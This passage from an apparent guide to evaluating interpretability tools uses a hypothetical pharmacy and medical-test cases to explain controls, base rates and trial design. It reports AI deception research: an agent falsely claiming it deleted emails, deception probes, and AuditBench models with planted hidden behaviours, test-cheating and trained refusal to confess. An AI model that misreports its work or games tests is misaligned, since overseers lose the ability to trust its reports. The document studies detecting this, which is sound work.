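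In *Pando*, relevance patching also became less accurate as the rules grew more complex. It predicted 97% of decisions when the rule used one field, 90% with two, 71% with three and 61% with four. An accuracy of 61% is not far above guessing, though the tool still helped GPT-5.1 identify which fields mattered. A supplier could truthfully advertise only the 97% result.

For the pharmacy, the engineer could make copies of the model that send 100%, 50%, 20% and 5% of prescription-drug questions to a pharmacist regardless of the danger, and confirm each rate by asking the copy a few thousand questions. The supplier then runs the tool on several copies at each rate, mixed with unmodified ones. Suppose the tool finds the rule in nearly every copy at 50% but only half of those at 20%. If it then found nothing in the pharmacy's real model, that would rule out a strong version of the fault but not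 a weak one. Before the test, the pharmacy should work out the rate at which the fault would start to harm customers, because that is the rate that matters.

### The minimum to ask for

The controls depend on what the tool produces.

| Reading | Negative control | Positive control |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | The same model with random weights, which should change the heatmap | Questions with several drugs, where the answer depends on a known pair |
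| Probe score | The same probe on at least 20 random versions of the model, and on shuffled labels | Pairs of questions that differ only in the property the probe should detect |
| SAE feature | The three half-random baselines, and an SAE trained on a random model | Artificial activations with known features, including rare ones |
| Circuit | Random circuits of the same size | A model with a planted rule, and a second model with a different rule |
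| Agent's diagnosis | A question about a behaviour that the model doesn't have | Models with planted rules of several strengths, mixed with unmodified models |

A model with random weights is a poor control for an agent, because the model writes gibberish and the agent will notice. A false premise is harder to detect. The pharmacy could check that its model doesn't give shorter answers to customers who mention their age, then ask the agent why it does. The agent passes if it reports that it found no difference, and fails if it describes the neurons supposedly responsible.

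For every control, the supplier should report how many models or questions it used, how many false findings and misses occurred, and how well the same analyst did without the tool. Even if an agent makes no false findings on 20 negative controls, its true rate of false findings could be as high as 17%. If it finds the planted rule in all 17 models tested, the pharmacy can be confident that it would find at least 80% of rules of that kind and strength.

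Those 37 diagnoses would take a Silico subscriber four to eight weeks at the rate the subscription allows. A pharmacy that can't wait should start with the false premises, which need only the agent's time, not fine-tuning. If the agent explains several behaviours that don't exist, the pharmacy doesn't need to pay for the remaining diagnoses.

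## Testing whether the reading predicts the behaviour that matters

A probe can pass every control and still not help the pharmacy decide whether to release its model. The pharmacy's probe flags risky questions, including the warfarin question that the model answers correctly, but the pharmacy is worried about answers that leave out a warning. The probe can't identify those because the pharmacists labelled its training questions without looking at the answers.

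The pharmacy could train a new probe on answers that its pharmacists had marked as missing a warning. Even that probe might fail in use, because the model could detect a dangerous pair and then drop the warning in a later layer that the probe doesn't read. Customers might also phrase their questions in ways the developer never collected, and the pattern the probe learned might not hold for them. To find out, the pharmacy has to record the probe's scores on real customer questions and compare them with the model's answers. Hospitals have run studies like this on software that predicts disease.

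### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a software company that supplies more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

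In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of only 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Patients with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap in accuracy to Epic's labels. Epic counted every case billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting treatment that had already started. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.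 Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of the same model at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures therefore held at some hospitals, but a hospital could not know whether they held there without testing the model on its own patients.

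The pharmacy would repeat Epic's mistake if it trained a probe on answers that its staff had corrected. Staff correct only the errors they notice, so the probe might learn to find those and miss the rest.

### Designing the study

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, similar to what Epic had reported. Better labels may explain part of the improvement. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained the new version on labels based on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which Wong and colleagues also used to score it.

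A buyer of an interpretability tool can copy much of their design. They included every eligible adult over a continuous period, so the sample had the same mix of easy and hard cases as ordinary work. The pharmacy should take every question from one month, or a random sample of them, rather than questions picked for clarity.

The pharmacy should also count the cases the tool can't score. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, that removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases at the chosen threshold, or 42% of all sepsis cases.

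The people who set the reference standard should not see the readings. This is difficult in a hospital where the alarm is already in use. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt the doctor to order them. The alert would then help create the label that makes it correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level, which suggests the effect was small. The pharmacy can avoid the problem by running the probe silently at first. Two pharmacists would mark whether each answer is missing a warning before anyone looked at the scores. They also need to check a random sample of answers the probe didn't flag, to find the cases it missed.

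The pharmacy should choose its threshold before the test. To catch 60% of cases, Epic's model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Wong and colleagues set each threshold using the same data they tested it on. That is fair for comparing hospitals, but a hospital using the model has to choose its threshold before its patients arrive. The pharmacy could choose its threshold using March's questions and test it on April's.

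Finally, the study should report results for each subgroup. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, warn that average accuracy and AUC can stay high while a tool fails badly for some groups. If 2% of the pharmacy's dangerous cases are in Spanish and the probe misses all of them, its overall sensitivity falls only from 95% to 93%. Wong and colleagues checked Epic's model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The model's performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, and they found none for which it did disproportionately badly.

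### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose the pharmacy's model leaves out a necessary warning once in every 1,000 conversations. Over 100,000 conversations, that makes 100 true cases. A probe with 95% sensitivity finds 95 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 99,900 conversations, which is 999 false alarms. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 95/1,094, or 8.7%. In general,

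PPV = (sensitivity × r) / (sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r))

where r is the base rate, the share of all cases that are true cases.

A supplier can easily produce a much better figure by testing the same probe on equal numbers of good and bad answers.

| Test | True cases | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test, specificity 99% | 500 of 1,000 | 475 | 5 | 99% |
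| Real use, specificity 99% | 100 of 100,000 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Real use, specificity 99.9% | 100 of 100,000 | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Whether 8.7% is good enough depends on what happens to flagged answers. If a pharmacist spends two minutes on each one, they will find 95 dangerous answers in about 36 hours, which is well worth the time if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the software blocks every flagged answer, more than nine in ten of the affected customers will lose a good answer.

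The AUC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Epic's second version had an AUC of 0.92 and a PPV of 20% at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland. At Oregon Health & Science University, its AUC was 0.85, but its PPV was 26% because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

The AUC also averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce far too many false alarms. In an example from interpretability, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026, *AgentDecept*) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as clearing out an inbox, and put them under pressure, for instance by limiting how many searches they could make. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

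A probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others, but it did much worse at a low false-alarm rate.

| False alarms per turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

These shares are rough because there were so few deceptive runs. The false-alarm rates also understate how many honest runs would be flagged, because they apply to a single turn (one step of a task), and the runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs. In 100,000 runs with 100 deceptive ones, the probe would flag some 15,000 runs, of which about 19 would be deceptive. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the actual number of flagged runs would be lower. A buyer should ask for sensitivity and specificity in the same unit, preferably the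 one that staff have to review.

The base rate also varies between models. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived the user in about 25% of the runs the judge could decide, and Claude Opus 5 did so in none. On Claude Opus 5's runs, every flag from a deception probe would have been a false alarm, however high the probe's AUC.

### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove personal data from customers' messages to its AI agents before other systems processed them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the filter the two companies built. A probe predicts whether each token belongs to a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The probe reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the larger model that answers the customer. An SAE splits those activations into 32,768 features,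 and a classifier uses the features to make the prediction.

The team didn't want to train on customers' real data, so they trained the probe on messages written by a language model. They tested it on similar messages, on a mixture closer in format to real ones, and on real messages from Rakuten. This is a good design because the last test measures how well the probe handles the change from synthetic to real messages, which it would face in use.

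Probes that used SAE features held up considerably better on real messages than probes that used the raw activations. This surprised Goodfire's researchers because most earlier studies had found no such advantage. They suggest the large amount of Japanese text may be one reason. On English text alone, the SAE probes did not do better.

The comparison with other methods was mixed. The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when the team asked it to find the personal data. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV, so a score of 96% means neither is below 92%. A buyer should ask which of the three test sets the 96% comes from, because PPV depends on how common personal data is. The probe also cost 10 to 500 times less than larger language models with comparable accuracy. However, DeBERTa, a small language model that the team fine-tuned for the task, found as many items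 as the SAE probe by one measure and more by another. Goodfire says fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that probes are easier to extend because a company can add one for a new kind of data without retraining the others.

Rakuten would learn more from the share of messages in which any personal data remained after filtering than from either of these measures. An "exact match" requires the probe to mark exactly the right tokens, so it fails if the probe removes a phone number and one harmless word beside it. A "partial match" requires only half the tokens, so it can succeed even if part of a customer's address gets through.

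Goodfire's report also doesn't state how many real messages the team tested or how often the probe flagged harmless text. Goodfire's marketing page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, advertises "best-in-class recall" (recall is another word for sensitivity). That is hard to reconcile with the report, in which DeBERTa did better on partial matches.

Goodfire says Rakuten deployed the probes. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, Rakuten confirms in general terms that it uses guardrails to remove personal data. Deployment shows that the customer was satisfied with the probes, but it doesn't measure their accuracy.

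The case is still good evidence that a probe can carry over from artificial data to one company's real messages. It was a favourable case, since anyone can read a message and see whether it contains a phone number. Because the case concerns what is in the customer's message, it also does not support the claim that a tool can predict how a model will behave.

### Deception probes on new data

A probe for deception is supposed to predict behaviour. In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a model state simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. The probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on quite different scenarios, such as one where a model hides insider trading.

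Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, asked six models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Their best probes distinguished the two with more than 90% accuracy, while probes on the smallest models did no better than chance. Even 90% accuracy is too low for detecting a rare behaviour. If a probe were right about 90% of deceptive answers and 90% of honest ones, and one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, fewer than 1% of the answers it flagged would be deceptive. Boxo and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that argues for a wrong answer on request may not be deceiving anyone.

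Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the recipe from early 2025 on Gemma 2 9B, using ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. The AUC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. On the dataset with an AUC of 0.374, lies usually scored lower than honest answers.

The activations contained the information needed to detect deception. When the researchers trained a new probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure even if its probe performed close to chance on a different kind of deception.

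The standard probe's false alarms included harmless fiction and an answer from the model playing a Boeing spokesperson under instructions to protect the company. A customer had asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model told the truth. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when a model departs from its role, even if that role calls for a lie.

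They recommend a separate probe for each type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. When they picked the best of these for each dataset, the average AUC rose to 0.797, but that figure is inflated because they chose each probe after seeing how it performed. In a fairer test, on artificial datasets where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. However, on the dataset where the standard probe did worst, even the best specific probe reached an AUC of only 0.697. A buyer concerned about one type of deception should therefore probably choose a probe for that type, and still test it on the buyer's own cases.

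### What counts as deception

All these figures depend on someone knowing which answers were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai helped build the early 2025 probe. Their paper is about strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

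A misleading answer may not be strategic. A stick insect fools birds without intending to, while a bluffing poker player acts on a guess about what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the insect. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the information the model has about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

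Role-play makes it harder to label answers as lies. In one scenario from MASK, a popular honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If a probe doesn't flag such an answer, it may have missed a lie or correctly distinguished fiction from lying, but the benchmark counts a miss either way.

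A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and call the model deceptive if it says the opposite in another. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They concluded that Gemini had probably accepted the claim, in which case it was wrong about its identity but not lying.

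Researchers can partly work around the lack of confirmed examples of strategic deception, but each method is incomplete. They can take labels from the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but this misses any deception the model doesn't write out. They can train a model to hold a known false belief, but they still have to check that the model believes it. A probe trained on simple lies may well detect strategic ones, but nobody can measure how well without examples of strategic deception to test it on.

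Many buyers can test a tool without establishing whether the model intended to deceive. Zhang and colleagues labelled a run as deceptive if the agent's report materially misled the user, whatever the reason. Suppose the pharmacy's model tells a customer that it has checked a drug database. The pharmacy can use the server log to verify this, and a false claim could hurt the customer even if the model didn't intend to deceive. The pharmacy can count these false claims and calculate a probe's sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) for detecting them.

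A test of deception detection should count each kind of deception separately. In Zhang and colleagues' test, only two of the 39 deceptive runs involved concealment or evasion without an outright false statement, so it provides almost no evidence of how well probes detect those kinds.

A developer who fears that a model is hiding its abilities until after release will find the question of intent harder to avoid. No supplier can yet give a trustworthy estimate of the share of such cases its tool would detect. Smith and colleagues point out that even if a detector works, a company needs evidence that it does before taking a step as costly as pausing deployment.

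## Testing whether decisions improve

Even a probe that reliably predicts missing warnings might not improve the pharmacy's decision about releasing its model. The release team could have found the same fault by asking the model a few hundred questions, or could misread a correct report and release the model anyway. A separate test should therefore compare the decisions that the same people, or similar ones, make with the tool and without it.

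Mondal and Bhardwaj define the utility of an AI system in much the same way, as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used it:

U = C(with the tool) − C(without the tool)

C stands for a list of measures. They prefer a list to a single score because an average can hide a loss on one measure behind a gain on another. A release team might want four:

- correct decisions, counting faulty models released and sound models held back separately
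- the time each decision takes
- the cost of the tool and of following up what it reports
- false confidence, meaning wrong decisions that the reviewer felt sure about

The result also depends on what the tool is compared with. A supplier will tend to compare it with using no tool at all. The pharmacy should also compare it with the cheapest alternative that doesn't look inside the model, such as a script that sends the model hundreds of varied questions and summarises the answers. If the script improves decisions as much, the pharmacy has no reason to buy the tool.

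### Who gets the tool, and when

The simplest design is to give the tool to a randomly chosen half of the participants. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a Japanese trial from 2021 in which 22 physicians each diagnosed 16 written cases. Eleven also saw a list of ten diagnoses suggested by an AI for each case. The list left out the correct diagnosis in half the cases, so the trial could measure the harm from bad lists as well as the help from good ones. But with only 11 physicians in each group, one group could easily have been more skilled by chance.

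A crossover trial avoids that problem. Each person works with the tool on some cases and without it on others, in random order, so their own results serve as the comparison. This design needs fewer people, but what they learn from the tool can carry over to the cases they do without it. Once the tool has shown a reviewer that a model ignores which drugs are paired, the reviewer will look for that fault in every later model. The pharmacy would need to vary the faults or use separate groups.

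Researchers can also show each participant the same case several times, adding information each time. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap explaining it. The last gain was not statistically significant. A supplier could advertise a six-point improvement from "explainable AI" even though more than five of those points came with the prediction alone. Some of the gain might also have come from looking at the scan again.

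A before-and-after study in which everyone gets the tool can show that people changed their minds, but it needs a comparison group that takes a second look without the tool to show why. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan and then consulted an AI. The researchers were also studying bias, so they randomised whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman, but they did not randomise access to the AI. A buyer who sees "randomised" in a supplier's report should check what was randomised.

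### Explanations of a biased model

Suppliers often argue that explanations help people notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 457 hospital clinicians between April 2022 and January 2023, using AI models that are now several years old. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All the clinicians saw AI predictions, and 226 also saw explanations.

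Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) describes a study in which researchers deliberately biased some of the models that clinicians used. Predictions from a standard model, together with explanations, raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not prevent the decline.

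University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the explanations highlighted the irrelevant information the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had this evidence of the fault and still followed the model. This is why the FDA researchers made usefulness a separate criterion from fidelity.

If the study had used only the standard model, it would have reported a gain and missed the larger loss. A trial of an interpretability tool therefore has to include faulty models and some cases where the tool's report is wrong. A release team could do better than clinicians answering a survey, because it has hours for each decision and may include engineers, but the supplier should have to show that it does.

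### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simple methods on practical tasks, and the simple methods usually won. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained classifiers to detect users who ask a model for help with something harmful. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals. The team trained the classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks.

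An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUC of about 0.999 on the new examples. Probes that used a single SAE feature did worse. Using five or more features closed most of the gap, but these probes still lost more accuracy on new jailbreaks than the ordinary probe did. The team had expected them to lose less, because a probe limited to a few clear concepts should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations helped, but not enough.

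SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a feature that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests. The team fixed this before training the final probes, so some of the linear probe's success may be due to the SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts that scored highest on an ordinary probe. Their study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They also tried conditions that might favour SAEs, including few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. In every condition, the SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression on the raw activations.

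SAEs did win on some individual datasets, so Kantamneni and colleagues combined several methods and let the combination use whichever worked best. They could not build a combination with SAEs that consistently beat one made only of simple methods. This is a good test for a buyer that already has simple methods, because it measures what the new tool adds. A supplier has much less reason than these researchers to look hard for a strong baseline, but according to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers did so.

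*AxBench* (2025) tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. The benchmark covers 500 concepts. For example, the model might have to answer "where should I visit today?" while mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. A second model judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Strengthening the SAE feature that best predicted the concept worked less well than fine-tuning the model or asking it in the prompt to mention the concept. If the pharmacy wants more warnings about bleeding, it should try asking for them in the prompt before paying for steering.

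This result may be partly due to how *AxBench* chose its features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to select and relabel SAE features. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning. SAEs can therefore steer better than the original comparison suggested, but a customer with enough labelled data to choose the features could often use it to fine-tune the model instead.

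Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that probing tasks like DeepMind's are a poor test of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe, because the task doesn't require anyone to understand the features. A fairer test would let a person use their understanding of the features. For example, a model that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. With an SAE, an engineer can find the gender features and switch them off, without collecting new data in which gender and profession are unrelated. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which makes this example less impressive.

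A buyer needs a tool for a particular job, so a product meant to flag harmful requests should do that better than a linear probe, even if Marks is right about what the experiments reveal about SAEs. The evidence is mixed, though. SAE probes transferred better than ordinary ones to Rakuten's real messages, which is another reason to run the comparison on the buyer's own data.

### Finding faults that nobody has named

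Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a different defence in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026). In the tasks where SAEs lost, researchers had already named the concept they wanted to detect or steer. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so it starts at a disadvantage on such tasks. SAEs have done better when researchers were looking for unknown concepts, such as the qualities of a headline that predict how many people click on it, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

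By this argument, the pharmacy should use a probe to detect missing warnings and an SAE to look for unknown faults in its model. The distinction is sensible and fits most of the results. But a customer can also look for unknown faults without an SAE, and *AuditBench* compares the alternatives.

The benchmark's researchers made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They also trained the models not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was flattery. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. The researchers ran each of the 13 set-ups 16 times on every model.

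| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scripted text completion: a second model writes many openings, and the target continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
| Scripted user messages: the target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Scripted prefilling: the target has to begin its answer with chosen words | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the script | 34.5% to 35.0% |
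| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. The five that do, including SAEs and steering, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the two groups with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A supplier that tested its product only on the easiest group could truthfully report a gain that would not appear on most of the other models.

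The SAEs, which Goodfire had released publicly, provided little overall benefit on any group of models. They did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one model, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAEs, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about specific laws. Even here, the scripted versions of text completion and prefilling each succeeded in 15 runs. This is evidence that SAEs can uncover an unknown fault, as Peng and colleagues argue, but also that simpler methods may do it more reliably.

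*AuditBench* also found that users don't always make good use of what a tool reveals. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems and their input and output formats, which would count as useful evidence in a test of the tool alone. But the agent using the tool asked general questions about coding and puzzles, and never checked whether the model cheated in this way.

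In two thirds of the runs that offered unscripted text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many pursued ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering did the most damage because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

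The benchmark measures false confidence poorly because it doesn't penalize an agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, whereas a pharmacy would have to investigate all ten. The benchmark also tests an AI agent, not people. Haiku 4.5 is no longer among the stronger models, and a better agent might make more use of the same readings. In the hidden-objective auditing game, by contrast, three of four human teams succeeded. Tools that look inside a model may also matter more when the model underperforms on purpose, since *AuditBench* cites an earlier game in which auditors without internal access failed to identify such models.

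### When an accurate test doesn't change the outcome

A tool can also help people find faults without preventing any harm. The NHS-Galleri trial of a cancer blood test, which found no fall in combined stage III and IV diagnoses, shows how this can happen in medicine. A separate paper on the test's accuracy, *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026), reports that specificity was 99.55% and that 52% of people with a positive result had cancer, which are impressive figures for screening healthy people. Sensitivity was weaker, at 31% of all cancers diagnosed within a year of the test.

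The researchers planned the trial expecting late-stage diagnoses to fall by about 20%. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) give the counts behind the disappointing result in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*. In the tested group, 341 people had a stage IV diagnosis of one of the 12 cancers, compared with 394 in the other group. But the tested group had more stage III diagnoses, 360 compared with 287, which cancelled out the difference.

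Doctors might otherwise have found some of the extra stage III cancers at stage IV, but others might never have caused harm. Sasieni and colleagues say they can't distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis with the current data. They will count cancer deaths three and six years after the last visits, but the trial wasn't large enough to reliably detect a difference in deaths.

The researchers chose late-stage diagnoses as the outcome because they could count them much sooner than deaths. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* quotes a researcher who warns that it is difficult to predict deaths from late-stage diagnoses when a test combines many cancers. A release team faces a similar choice. It can take just a week to count the faults a tool finds, but many may be harmless quirks that no customer would have noticed.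 The number of faulty models the team releases is closer to what matters, and the number of customers harmed is closer still.

Follow-up tests may also delay care for other patients. epocrates reports on a study that linked the trial to modest delays in cancer diagnosis, which suggests that the extra referrals took up hospitals' capacity. An interpretability tool that raises many plausible concerns would similarly take engineers' time away from other work.

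The accuracy figures were not enough to settle what to do with these results, and experts have disagreed. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, reports that an editorial published with the trial gave an "unambiguous 'no'" to whether the test is ready for population-wide screening. *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes a split among the FDA's advisers, one of whom changed his vote twice.

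A release team could easily copy one feature of the trial. The researchers took blood from everyone but stored the control group's samples without testing them. A pharmacy could likewise run its tool on every model, withhold some of the reports from reviewers, and later check whether those reports identified faults that the reviewers missed.

### A trial for a release team

Suppose the pharmacy is considering an AI agent that writes a diagnostic report on each new version of its model. The pharmacy could use the following test to find out whether these reports improve its release decisions.

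1. Collect 12 versions of the model. Six leave out necessary warnings often enough to harm customers, and six don't. Old versions with faults that came to light after release are best, because planted faults may be easier to find. An engineer who takes no part in the reviews confirms how each version behaves.
2. Recruit six reviewers from the staff who would make the real decision. Give them three hours to decide whether to release or hold each version.
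3. Let every reviewer chat with the model and see the usual test results. For four versions they get nothing else, for four they also get the script's summary of several hundred answers, and for four they get the tool's report. Randomise the order, and arrange the rota so that two reviewers see each version under each condition.
4. At a random point, give each reviewer a thirteenth version with a report that the engineer knows is wrong. Score it separately. Tell all the reviewers at the start that some reports may be wrong.
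5. Before revealing the answer, ask how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the version has a serious fault. Record the time taken.
6. Set the rule for buying in advance. For example, a faulty version released costs ten points, a sound version held back costs one, and the tool has to score fewer points than the script.

The reviews would take 234 hours of staff time. The 12 reports would take one to three weeks at the rate a Silico subscription allows. The results, leaving out the thirteenth version, might look like this:

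| | Usual tests only | With the script | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions released (of 12 decisions) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Sound versions held back (of 12 decisions) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 24) | 16 | 19 | 17 |
| Wrong decisions made with over 90% confidence | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Typical time per decision | 2 h 50 min | 2 h 20 min | 1 h 50 min |
| Points | 62 | 32 | 34 |

A supplier could truthfully report from these figures that its tool halved the number of faulty releases and saved an hour per decision. But the script prevented just as many, and the tool's users were more often confident but wrong. Under its own rule, the pharmacy should use the script.

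These numbers are too small to prove much. If the tool had no effect, a difference as large as six faulty releases against three would still occur about 40% of the time. The pharmacy would need about 80 decisions per condition, more than three times as many as in this trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 80%. Repeated decisions about the same 12 versions also provide less information than decisions about new ones, so the pharmacy would need more versions as well as more reviewers.

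AI agents can make many more test decisions than staff can, at lower cost. The pharmacy could have an agent make the same decisions several hundred times, as *AuditBench* did, and use the results to improve the script and the format of the tool's report before any staff take part. The pharmacy would still need the trial with people, because a pharmacist may understand a report that confuses an agent, or trust one that an agent would check.

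## What the supplier must report, at sale and after every change

A trial with staff takes weeks, so a buyer will usually start with the supplier's own figures for how often the tool is wrong. A single accuracy percentage isn't enough, because if one answer in 1,000 lacks a necessary warning, a probe that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

### The error report

Suppose a supplier offers the pharmacy a probe that detects answers that leave out a warning. A usable error report would fit on one page. The figures in this example are invented.

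| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Probe 2.1, reading layer 18 of the pharmacy's model of 1 March |
| Faulty answers tested | 330, from questions that pharmacists wrote to provoke a missing warning |
| Sound answers tested | 10,000, drawn at random from April's conversations |
| Reference standard | Two pharmacists who had not seen the scores |
| Threshold | 0.30, chosen on March's answers |
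| Missed faults | 15 of 300, or 5% (95% confidence interval 3% to 8%) |
| False alarms | 100 of 10,000, or 1% (0.8% to 1.2%) |
| Discarded cases | 30 faulty answers that were too long for the probe |
| Search | 40 candidate probes; this one did best on March's answers |
| Known failures | Questions in Spanish; foreign brand names |

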